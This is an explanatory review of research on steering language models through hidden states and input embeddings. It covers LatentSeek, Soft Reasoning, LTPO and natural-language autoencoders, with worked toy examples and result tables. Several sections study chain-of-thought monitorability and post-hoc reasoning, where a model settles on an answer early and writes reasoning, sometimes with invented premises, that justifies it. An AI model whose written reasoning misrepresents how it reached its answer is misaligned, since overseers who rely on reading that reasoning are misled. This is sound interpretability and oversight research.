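# Steering a language model's hidden states and input embeddings: changed answers and what the resulting text shows

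## How a model's answer can be changed from inside, and what "decoded text" means

A language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every word that might come next and picking one. This computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. People who want a different answer from a model usually retrain the weights or reword the question. Steering instead leaves the weights alone and alters numbers that arise while the model runs, either its hidden states or the vectors that represent its input words. This can change the answer. The surrounding text may then be fluent, contain invented facts that fit the new answer, or be close to gibberish and still end in the right number. Researchers draw quite different conclusions from such results, partly because they edit in different places and partly because "decoded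 text" has at least four meanings in this literature.

### From prompt to next token

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its input embedding. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) represents the whole prompt's embeddings as a matrix X with one row per token and d columns, where d is the length of each embedding. Context does not yet affect these vectors, so the token "bank" has the same embedding in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

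The model adds context in its layers. Each position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the input embedding. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes two operations inside each layer: attention, which fetches information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, it has 1,600 entries.

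After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the last hidden state is that token's score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The model samples a token from these probabilities or picks the most likely one. It then appends that token's embedding to the input and runs its layers again for the next position.

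This loop also lets early layers use results from late ones. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 10 can never use what layer 20 computed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through a written token. They therefore describe the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while answering, as a form of working memory.

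He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this in *Ceiling of a Task*. One pass through a model has a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is, whereas writing T tokens takes T passes, each building on the last. In one of their tests, small transformers multiply a long string of elements from A₅, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Models that write down the running product after every element solve the task at every length tested. Without the written products, accuracy falls towards chance (one in 60) once the string is too long for the model's depth.

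These theorems don't require the written tokens to make sense to a person. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in their ordinary meaning because they were trained on human text, but that further training could undo this.

### Where an edit can enter

The earliest place to intervene is the input embeddings, which Saglam and Kalogerias edit to make a model's continuations less toxic. They add random noise to the embeddings, let the model write, and score the result with an outside toxicity classifier. From repeated trials, they estimate which direction in embedding space lowers the score. Then they move the embeddings a small step in that direction and repeat, typically fewer than four times. Every layer of the model processes the altered vectors.

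Researchers usually edit a middle layer, most often at the residual stream. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), they choose the stream because it is accessible throughout the forward pass and all parts of the model exchange information through it. But this also means that one change to the stream can disturb many later computations at once. The edit affects later words both through the token it helps to choose and directly, because attention in the layers above reads the altered vector when the model processes later positions.

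The last hidden state is different because no layers remain between it and the output head. An edit there can change only which token comes out, so it affects later text only through that token. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LatentSeek, a method for mathematical reasoning that edits this state.

### The steering formula

Most steering in a middle layer follows one formula:

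h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state that the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* breaks the procedure into choosing a layer, defining a vector, and adding the vector during the forward pass. The middle step is the one that needs a recipe, and the standard recipe is a difference of means. One collects a set D of paired inputs, x₊ showing the wanted behaviour and x₋ its opposite, records the hidden state at the same layer for each, and averages the differences. In the notation of *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), lightly simplified:

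v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(x₊) − h(x₋)]

Subtracting cancels whatever the two sides have in common, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to a single pair. The result should be the direction in which the two behaviours differ, though it may also include other differences, as the example below will show.

The method comes from two 2023 papers. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference between their activations at a few positions. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with "you are so beautiful". Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues) used hundreds of pairs and added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt. Each pair consisted of the same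 multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. On questions about accepting correction, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1.

Later work takes the two sides of the subtraction from different sources. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) sort yes-or-no questions by the answer the model eventually gives. They record the hidden state at the last token before the chain of thought, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and subtract the mean for the "no" cases from the mean for the "yes" cases. The resulting vector represents the difference between the model's eventual answers rather than between two texts a researcher wrote.

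Researchers also differ on where to add v. According to the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), some steer every position during generation, while others steer only the last token of the query, hoping the effect will carry forward. They usually choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, while Cox and colleagues chose the layer at which their vector best predicted the final answer.

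Steering strengths cannot be compared directly across papers, because the multiplier α scales a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the data. Panickssery and colleagues mostly used multipliers of 1 or 2, while Cox and colleagues went up to 20. Both groups found an upper limit. Panickssery and colleagues kept to a limited range because larger multipliers degraded the text, and Cox and colleagues had to stop most of their sweeps when the outputs no longer contained an answer in the required format.

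### A two-answer example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and hidden states with two entries. The output head's row is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. If the last hidden state is h = (2, 1), the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, and softmax gives A a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 0.73.

Adding v = (−1, 1) at strength 1 changes the state to (1, 2), which swaps the two scores and gives B a probability of 0.73. The model's weights stay the same. At strength α, the score of B minus the score of A is 2α − 1, so the two answers tie at α = 0.5. At α = 2, the state is (0, 3) and B has a probability of 0.95. Adding (0, 2) to the original state instead gives (2, 3) and the same probability of 0.73 for B, so someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell which vector was added.

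One cannot work out the final scores by hand after a real edit in a middle layer, because the layers above it are not linear. But one feature of the toy case carries over. The vector (−1, 1) pushes towards the letter B, whatever option B stands for, so if the options were listed in the other order, it would push towards the opposite opinion.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering favours an answer's letter or its meaning in four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering still raised the original target letter relative to its rival by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the intended meaning fell by 0.33 relative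 to its rival. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. Cox and colleagues guard against letter effects by shuffling the order of the options and translating each letter back into "yes" or "no" before they average.

### Four things called decoded text

After editing a model's hidden states or input embeddings, researchers commonly present some text as the model's output or as decoded from the vector. How they obtained the text determines what it is evidence for.

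The most familiar kind of decoded text is the *steered continuation*, the text a model writes while an edit is active. In one example from Cox and colleagues, the unsteered model states a true premise and correctly answers a sports question involving Lionel Messi. When the "yes" vector is added at strength 8, the answer flips and the chain of thought includes the claim that Messi is a basketball player. They call this confabulation, in which the reasoning uses false premises to support the steered answer. They distinguish it from non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report something similar in models deciding whether to call an outside tool. Steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified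 the flip.

A continuation shows how the model behaves under the edit. It is not a translation of the edited vector. Cox and colleagues made their vector by comparing the averages of "yes" and "no" cases over a large set of questions, so the model most likely supplied the basketball player afterwards, in the layers above the edit and over many further tokens.

A *direct readout* skips the further computation. It applies the output head to an edited last-layer state and takes the highest-scoring token, as in the toy example, where (1, 2) reads as B. Li and colleagues read the opening stretch of a solution from their edited states this way, one token per state, and then let the model continue from those tokens. Each readout shows only which token scores highest for that vector. Researchers also apply the output head to states from earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. The result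 is again a ranking of single tokens, which is poorly suited to anything that takes a sentence to express.

The usual way to turn edited input embeddings into text is *nearest-token projection*, which *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines as replacing each edited vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "nine" with embedding (1, 0) and "five" with embedding (0, 1), and an edit moves the vector for "nine" to (0.8, 0.3). The dot products are 0.8 and 0.3, so projection still gives "nine", but the model computes with (0.8, 0.3). *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) alters a question's embeddings so slightly that the token sequence stays the same, and searches for alterations under which the model keeps its correct answer but reasons wrongly.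 The projected text can therefore reveal little about what the edited input does. Khashabi and colleagues also trained soft prompts (input vectors that need not match any real token) for one task whose nearest words describe an unrelated task.

The remaining kind is a *decoder's description*, in which a separately trained model turns a hidden state into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first receives a hidden state h in place of a token's embedding and writes a short text z. The second reconstructs h from z alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, and the pairs they evaluate recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the original states. This objective does not require z to be readable or even to be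 about the content of h. Readability comes from initial training on text summaries and a penalty that keeps the first model's output close to ordinary language.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares this method with an activation oracle, a copy of the model under study that is fine-tuned to answer a researcher's questions about a hidden state. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, and its output depends on both the question and the hidden state.

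In either case, the text is a second model's description of the state, and that description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, for instance by naming a king when the passage had mentioned only his dynasty. They call these errors confabulations too, but they are the describing model's errors and are unrelated to false premises in a steered chain of thought.

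In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. The edited description clearly described the intended state, but it did not reliably predict what the model would write.

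Researchers interpret such edits in three ways. Li and colleagues argue that hidden states can carry reasoning that never becomes readable text. Cox and colleagues take an edit that flips the answer as evidence that the model decides before it starts to reason in words. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) derives that infinitely many different vectors can produce the same outputs, which supports the view that steering controls a model's output without explaining it. The three views differ on whether the unreadable words contribute to the right answer, whether the answer and the written reasoning can change separately, why steered text loses coherence and whether it has to, and whether anyone can put an edited state back into words.

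## The view that hidden states can reason without readable text

People who hold this view think the words of a chain of thought are a poor medium for a model's computation. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general case that reducing a hidden state to one token after every pass loses detail, because a token holds less information than the vector it came from. They argue that it also wastes time, because most tokens in a long chain of thought only keep the text grammatical and on topic. They call hidden states a "machine-native" medium that avoids both problems. If they are right, a search among a model's vectors should find better solutions than a search among its sentences, whether or not anyone can read the intermediate steps.

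The first attempts to act on this idea retrained the model, and *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) describes several of them. Coconut trains a model to use its last hidden state, instead of a token, as the next input embedding, while iCoT fine-tunes a model to absorb the steps of worked solutions. Li and colleagues found that iCoT averaged 39.7 per cent across four models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 68.8 per cent for the same models using an ordinary chain of thought. They attribute the gap to the training, which they think disturbs the hidden states and fails to use the information already in them. LatentSeek therefore uses latent optimisation, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts hidden vectors step by step for each problem to raise a reward.

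### The LatentSeek algorithm

LatentSeek first has the model solve the problem c with an ordinary chain of thought and stores the last-layer state behind each token. It keeps only the states for the first 5 to 30 per cent of the tokens, z₁ to z_N, with the share depending on the model and benchmark. The model then scores its own solution. If the score is too low, the program updates the kept states, and the output head turns each one into its highest-scoring token. The model continues from those tokens to a new complete solution, which it scores again. The loop ends when the score passes a threshold or after ten updates.

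The aim is to find the states whose solutions x earn the highest expected reward R:

z* = arg max E[R(x, c)], with x drawn from P(x | z, c)

The probability of a solution has two parts. The first N tokens come straight from the edited states, and the rest come from the model in the normal way:

P(x | z, c) = [P(x₁ | z₁) ⋯ P(x_N | z_N)] × [P(x_N₊₁ | x₁ … x_N, c) ⋯ P(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁, c)]

One cannot differentiate the reward directly, because picking a token is a discrete choice. Li and colleagues use a standard method from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient. It rests on the identity ∇P = P ∇log P, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into the expected value of R ∇log P(x | z, c). The logarithm splits the product above into a sum, and only one term of that sum contains zₜ. The update for each state, with step size η, is therefore

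zₜ ← zₜ + η E[R(x, c) ∇log P(xₜ | zₜ)]

In practice one solution per round stands in for the expectation.

For a softmax, ∇log P(xₜ | zₜ) is the output head's row for the chosen token minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. In the earlier two-token example, the state is (2, 1) and token A has a probability of 0.73, so the gradient is (1, 0) − (0.73, 0.27) = (0.27, −0.27). With a reward of −1 and a step size of 1, the state moves to (1.73, 1.27). The readout is still A, but its probability falls to 0.61. A second step moves the state to about (1.34, 1.66), and the readout changes to B.

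LatentSeek's rewards run from −1 to 0, so an update can only push a state away from the token it has just produced. The highest-scoring token then replaces it, whether or not the new token fits the words on either side, because each state is updated independently of its neighbours. Li and colleagues chose this independence, arguing that if later states depended on earlier ones, the optimisation would concentrate on the first state and explore much less.

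Li and colleagues support the choice of independent tokens with an analogy from complexity theory. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a checker with limited time questions several provers who cannot talk to one another during the questioning. A 1990 theorem shows that such a checker can verify every problem in NEXP, a very large class that contains NP. Li and colleagues compare each edited token to a prover, and the model's continuation and scoring to the checker. They prove that limiting the length of each prover's message leaves the class unchanged, so independent tokens need not limit what the procedure can express in principle. They call the analogy a heuristic guide because the proof does not address whether gradient steps would ever reach the right tokens.

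LatentSeek computes its reward by prompting the same model four times, to check whether the final answer is correct, whether the solution shows an understanding of the problem, whether the calculations are correct, and whether there is a definite answer at the end. It weights the four scores 1:1:2:2 and, in some settings, adds a score for correct formatting. None of the prompts covers grammar. On GSM8K, the self-scores agreed with the true answers about 83 per cent of the time.

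### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested five models with two prompts. In one they asked for the final answer in a box, and in the other they asked for JSON with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with an ordinary chain of thought and then with LatentSeek.

| Model | GSM8K, boxed | GSM8K, JSON | MATH-500, boxed | MATH-500, JSON | AIME2024, boxed | AIME2024, JSON |
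|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68.0 → 84.4 | 65.2 → 80.2 | 51.4 → 57.4 | 37.4 → 44.8 | 0.0 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.1 → 70.9 | 15.3 → 44.2 | 54.8 → 55.6 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 3.3 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.9 → 90.1 | 66.4 → 85.1 | 72.8 → 75.6 | 53.8 → 57.6 | 6.7 → 13.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 92.7 | 77.2 → 80.0 | 68.0 → 71.0 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 3.3 → 10.0 |
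| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 → 78.5 | 69.1 → 83.7 | 47.6 → 54.6 | 40.4 → 47.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 6.7 |

Accuracy rises in all 30 settings. AIME2024, an American exam for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. The average gain on this exam is about two problems per model.

LatentSeek produces its largest gains where the prompt had lowered the unedited score. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 68 per cent of GSM8K with boxed answers but only 15 per cent in JSON, so most of its JSON failures are presumably formatting failures. LatentSeek raises the JSON score to 44 per cent, still well below the unedited boxed score. When each model uses its better prompt, both with and without LatentSeek, the average gain on GSM8K is 7.2 points, mostly from Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

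Best-of-N sampling is a fairer comparison for LatentSeek than a single chain of thought. The model writes several solutions and picks one using the same self-scoring as LatentSeek, but the search is over text instead of hidden states. With ten samples in JSON format, best-of-N averaged 66.7 per cent on GSM8K, against 77.2 for LatentSeek, even though the sampling took at least five times as much computation. Without Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.9. But LatentSeek scored higher on all five models, and this comparison is probably the paper's best evidence for searching among hidden states.

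LatentSeek leaves many solutions unchanged. On GSM8K with boxed answers, it averaged 0.24 updates per problem with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05 with Qwen2.5-14B. At least 76 per cent of the 7B model's solutions and 95 per cent of the 14B model's therefore passed the first scoring and contain no edited tokens. The final texts are about as long as ordinary chains of thought in nearly every setting, so the gain doesn't come from longer text.

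To see how well the search could work with a better scoring method, Li and colleagues replaced the self-score with a perfect verifier, which returns 0 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise. Average accuracy over both prompts rose from 80.2 to 90.2 per cent on GSM8K, from 57.8 to 75.5 on MATH-500 and from 8.6 to 13.0 on AIME2024. When they then allowed up to 256 updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 82.8 per cent on MATH-500 and 23.3 on AIME2024, compared with 74.6 and 9.3 for GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024. They take this as a sign of how much a small model's hidden states can express.

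The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the perfect verifier uses the answer key and stops the search at the first match. These figures therefore measure only whether a right answer appears within 256 updates. An earlier method that searches over written solutions reached 81.8 and 20.0 per cent with the same small model and a budget of 256, using a trained scoring model instead of the answer key. LatentSeek needed fewer attempts on MATH-500, though, averaging about 62.

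### Controls and a rerun

In one control, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the starting states once and made no further updates. At all three noise levels they tried, GSM8K accuracy stayed at about 72 per cent with boxed answers and 61 per cent in JSON, slightly below the unedited averages of 73.4 and 61.6. Randomly disturbing the opening is evidently not enough to improve accuracy. But the noisy version made only one attempt per problem, while LatentSeek keeps solutions that score well and retries the others.

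In another control, every solution received a reward of −1 regardless of its quality. The GSM8K average in JSON fell from 77.2 to 63.0 per cent, close to the unedited level. Li and colleagues conclude that the self-score is essential for guiding the search, but the update rule suggests that it mainly determines which solutions are revised and when revision stops. The reward is a single number that multiplies the gradient of every state, so two negative rewards push the states in the same direction and differ only in how far. LatentSeek also uses the Adam optimiser, which makes the length of the first step practically independent of the size of the reward. The first update is therefore the same with a constant reward as with a self-score. With a constant −1, however, the loop never reaches the threshold and keeps rewriting solutions that were already right.

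The position of the edit also affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues edited a stretch starting 40 per cent of the way into the solution, GSM8K accuracy was 5.1 points lower with boxed answers and 10.0 points lower in JSON than when they edited the opening. Both results were still above the accuracy without editing.

Ye and colleagues reran LatentSeek with its official code on two of the models. For Qwen2.5-7B, their results on GSM8K and MATH-500 were within about two points of the originals. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with boxed answers, they measured 53.2 per cent where Li and colleagues had reported 78.5, which removes nearly all of the largest gain in that column. One possible reason is the extra formatting score in the original setting. On AIME2024, they measured 3.3 per cent for Llama under both prompts, and 10.0 and 6.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, all lower than the original figures.

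### Right answers after garbled openings

The argument that hidden states can reason without readable text relies more on the text of some edited solutions than on these averages. Li and colleagues examined the first three tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions on GSM8K and found frequent non-words, such as "thecy" and "theella", and stray names, such as "Sid".

In one case, two trains travel 80 miles west on one day and 150 miles north on the next, and the question is how far each has gone. The ordinary chain of thought is fluent but gives the wrong answer, 197.5. The edited solution begins "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two andLet" and continues like this for several lines, then ends with a normal sentence and the correct answer, 230.

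Another problem concerns a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30 per cent fewer in its third than in its second. Without the edit, the model answers 213. With the edit, it opens its solution with a phrase about the "total downloads of downloads", but later adds 60 + 180 + 126 and correctly gets 366. In a third case, about the odds of winning a lottery, the opening contains "let need calculate to calculate", and the answer changes from 5 to the correct 116.

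Li and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning path for a language model need not resemble human reasoning, so optimising hidden states may suit a model better than optimising its words. They also conclude that a wrong answer may lie close to a right one in latent space, even when the two texts look completely different, because a small adjustment to the opening states was enough to get from one to the other.

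The paper prints seven selected cases and calls them representative, but it doesn't report how often openings are garbled, either among all edited solutions or among the correct ones. In all seven, the answer goes from wrong to right, so they don't show how often a garbled opening is followed by a wrong answer. The visible end of each solution is in ordinary language. The unedited wrong answer of 197.5 appears again in a problem about how many television episodes someone watched on a Wednesday, which may be a copying error.

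In the two-token example, a slight push is enough to change the readout of a state near the tie between A and B. A short distance between two last-layer states can therefore mean only that the replacement token was already a close runner-up. The large change in the answer comes afterwards, as the model continues from different words.

### Searching with vectors that stand for no word

In LatentSeek, an edited state affects the rest of the solution only through the token it produces. The view gets a more direct test if the model computes with a vector that no word stands for. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, do this with the first token of the answer. They take the embedding z of the model's most likely opening token and make five noisy copies:

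xᵢ = z + σεᵢ

Here εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. Each copy goes at the end of the prompt as though it were a token. The model then always picks the most likely next token, so each vector leads to exactly one solution, and the method can search for solutions by searching over vectors.

The reward has two terms:

f(x) = r_verifier + r_coherence

For the first term, the same model reads all the candidate solutions and writes a new one. A candidate scores 1 if it matches that solution and 0 otherwise. The coherence term is the sum of the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens, which is low when the text is improbable under the model. Zhu and colleagues include it because small moves in some directions of embedding space can disrupt grammar or consistency. They say it only breaks ties between candidates with equal verifier scores. The formula as printed does not guarantee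 this, since log-probabilities summed over a long solution can easily differ by more than 1.

To choose the next vector, the method uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model estimates the reward at untried points from the points already scored, and the method picks the point with the highest expected improvement over the best reward so far, f*:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

This technique works badly with thousands of dimensions, so the search runs in 50 dimensions and a random matrix maps each point to a full embedding. The search takes at most four rounds. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights and no worked examples in the prompt, 65 per cent of GSM8K questions needed only one round.

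In that setting, Soft Reasoning scored 79.4 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 53.0 for an ordinary chain of thought and 75.2 for the best competing method without extra training. A method that fine-tuned the model scored 78.3. Soft Reasoning also beat the best competing method on Qwen2-7B (88.6 per cent to 82.0) and Mistral-7B (61.4 to 55.1). Each benchmark had 200 sampled questions, so each question accounts for half a percentage point.

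Removing the coherence term usually lowered accuracy. The Llama model dropped from 79.4 to 77.4 per cent on GSM8K, and Qwen2-7B dropped from 83.4 to 76.7 per cent on SVAMP, another set of school problems. But removing it sometimes helped; Qwen2-7B improved from 58.7 to 60.0 per cent on the harder GSM-Hard with worked examples in the prompt. Still, favouring probable text generally helped this method find right answers, which is evidence against the view that readability only hinders reasoning.

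With the Llama model, optimising more embeddings lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79.4 per cent with one embedding to 69.7 with five and 52.2 with twenty, which was no better than ordinary chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues suggest instability or overfitting as the cause.

They also looked for signs that the search affects the computation behind the answer. They identified neurons in the feed-forward networks that were more active in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, and these became more active as the search went on. Switching them off cut accuracy from 62.1 to 13.3 per cent, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut it to 41.9 per cent. This shows that the neurons matter for solving the problems, but not that the search succeeds by activating them.

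### Thought vectors tuned by confidence

Ye and colleagues go further with Latent Thought Policy Optimization, or LTPO. They append between 2 and 10 placeholder tokens to the prompt and tune the placeholders' embeddings, H, for each problem. The model writes nothing during the tuning. At each step the method adds Gaussian noise ε to H, runs the model once, and measures how confident its predictions are at the placeholder positions. The confidence at one position is

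C = −(1/k) Σ log P(v)

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. The minus sign may look like a mistake, but a more concentrated distribution does score higher. With k = 2, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the unlikely second token has a large negative logarithm. The reward R is the average of C over the placeholders, and the update is

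H ← H + η R(H + ε) ε / σ²

Each step moves H in the direction of the noise just tried, and moves it further when the model's confidence was higher. Over many steps, H therefore tends to move towards vectors that make the model more confident. After at most 20 steps, the model writes its solution once, using the vectors with the highest reward.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.4 per cent across five mathematics benchmarks with an ordinary chain of thought and 48.7 per cent with LTPO. The same prompt with untuned placeholders gave 45.9 per cent, so more than half of the gain came without any tuning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought, 54.4 per cent with untuned placeholders and 56.8 per cent with LTPO, so its gain came from the tuning. Each model solved five of the 30 problems in AIME2024 with LTPO, compared with two for Llama and three for Qwen with an ordinary chain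 of thought. SoftCoT, which trains a separate module to produce thought vectors, solved none.

LTPO is also much faster than LatentSeek, which has to write a full solution for every update. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Ye and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds per problem for LTPO and 49 to 62 seconds for LatentSeek. On AIME2024, solutions with LTPO averaged 1,420 tokens, about half the 2,886 of an ordinary chain of thought. Ye and colleagues suggest that the vectors hold, in compressed form, thinking that the model would otherwise write out. The wording of the prompts alone could account for some of the difference in length, which weakens it as evidence that hidden states can reason without readable text. The LTPO prompt asks for an efficient solution and, on simple problems, minimal description, while the ordinary one asks the model to reason step by step.

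In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, written reasoning helped far more than LTPO did. Raising the limit on Qwen3-14B's output from 4,096 to 64,000 tokens increased its average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems from 10 to 75 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought. LTPO added another 5 points, or three problems out of 60.

Searching for higher confidence can also lead to wrong answers. Ye and colleagues show that a small step towards higher confidence also raises expected accuracy only if the angle between the gradients of the two is less than 90 degrees. In one example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Two solutions were fluent, but the one ending in the wrong answer, 120, earned a reward of 6.375, while the one ending in the correct answer, 2220, earned 4.781.

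LTPO's printed solutions are in ordinary English throughout. One of them solves the same lottery problem as the LatentSeek solution that began with garbled text. It counts 90 ways to match exactly two numbers, 24 ways to match three and one way to match all four, for a total of 115 ways to win a prize. The chance that a prize winner has won the grand prize is therefore 1/115, and the requested sum of numerator and denominator is 116.

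## The view that an edit which flips the answer shows how the model decides

LatentSeek and LTPO alter hidden states to improve a model's answers, whereas Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) alter them to make right answers wrong. They do this in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, the revised version of their paper on post-hoc reasoning, to find out when a model settles on its answer. They argue that if a vector computed from hidden states before any reasoning can flip the answer that comes after the reasoning, the model had probably settled on an answer beforehand, and at least some of the reasoning served to justify it. They call this post-hoc reasoning and call the early answer the pre-committed answer.

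If Cox and colleagues are right, reading a chain of thought is a less reliable way to supervise a model than many people hope. But they don't always treat post-hoc reasoning as a fault. A model that is already confident gains little from deriving its answer again, and it may do better to keep a good first answer than to follow a mistake in its reasoning.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

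The experiments use five small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answers yes-or-no questions in four tasks, which are to spot anachronisms ("Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima"), judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and draw conclusions about the order of three objects. Each task has 500 questions for training and 500 for testing, and every prompt includes four worked examples with reasoning.

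The probe is the vector w described earlier, the difference between the average "yes" and "no" hidden states at the colon just before the reasoning starts. Cox and colleagues compute w from the training questions and score each test question by the cosine of the angle between w and that question's hidden state. They measure the probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

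The probe's AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It rounds to 1.000 for Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, although the model gets 13 per cent of those questions wrong. The probe must therefore track what the model will answer, including its wrong answers, rather than what is true.

The table compares these scores with other results for the same models. The third column shows the five models' average change in accuracy when they reason in words before answering. For the last two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning, first with an ellipsis and then with a lightly edited version that implies the opposite answer. Ranges run from the lowest model's result to the highest.

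| Task | Probe AUC | Gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed by ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by wrong reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

Probes are weakest on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues' explanation is that the models need the written steps to work out the order of the objects, so there is little for a probe to detect at the colon. This is plausible, but their results fit it only loosely. Sports questions gain almost as much from reasoning, and their probes are much better. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most (24 points) and has the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the worst. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis also rarely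 changes the answer on this task. The models may work out some of these answers when they reach the words "the best answer is", a few tokens after the point where the probe is applied.

The last column is evidence against taking "decided" to mean that the answer is fixed. On anachronisms the probes are nearly perfect, yet wrong reasoning changes more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning contrary reasoning can still change it.

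### Flipping the answer, and the control

A probe can predict an answer without detecting what causes it. To test for a causal role, Cox and colleagues steer with w at every position after the prompt. They use only questions that the model first answered correctly, and they steer towards the wrong answer. The steering strength rises from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, with a negative sign when steering towards "no". When the steering is strong enough, more than half of the answers flip.

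Any large disturbance might do the same, so they repeat the experiment with a control vector r. It is random, has the same length as w, and is at right angles to it:

r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖

In the earlier two-token example, the steering vector was (−1, 1). The vector (1, 1) has the same length and is at right angles to it. Adding (1, 1) to the state (2, 1) gives (3, 2). Both scores rise by 1, so token A's probability stays at 0.73. In a real model, the control isn't this harmless, because the layers above the edit are not linear and adding a random vector can disrupt what they compute.

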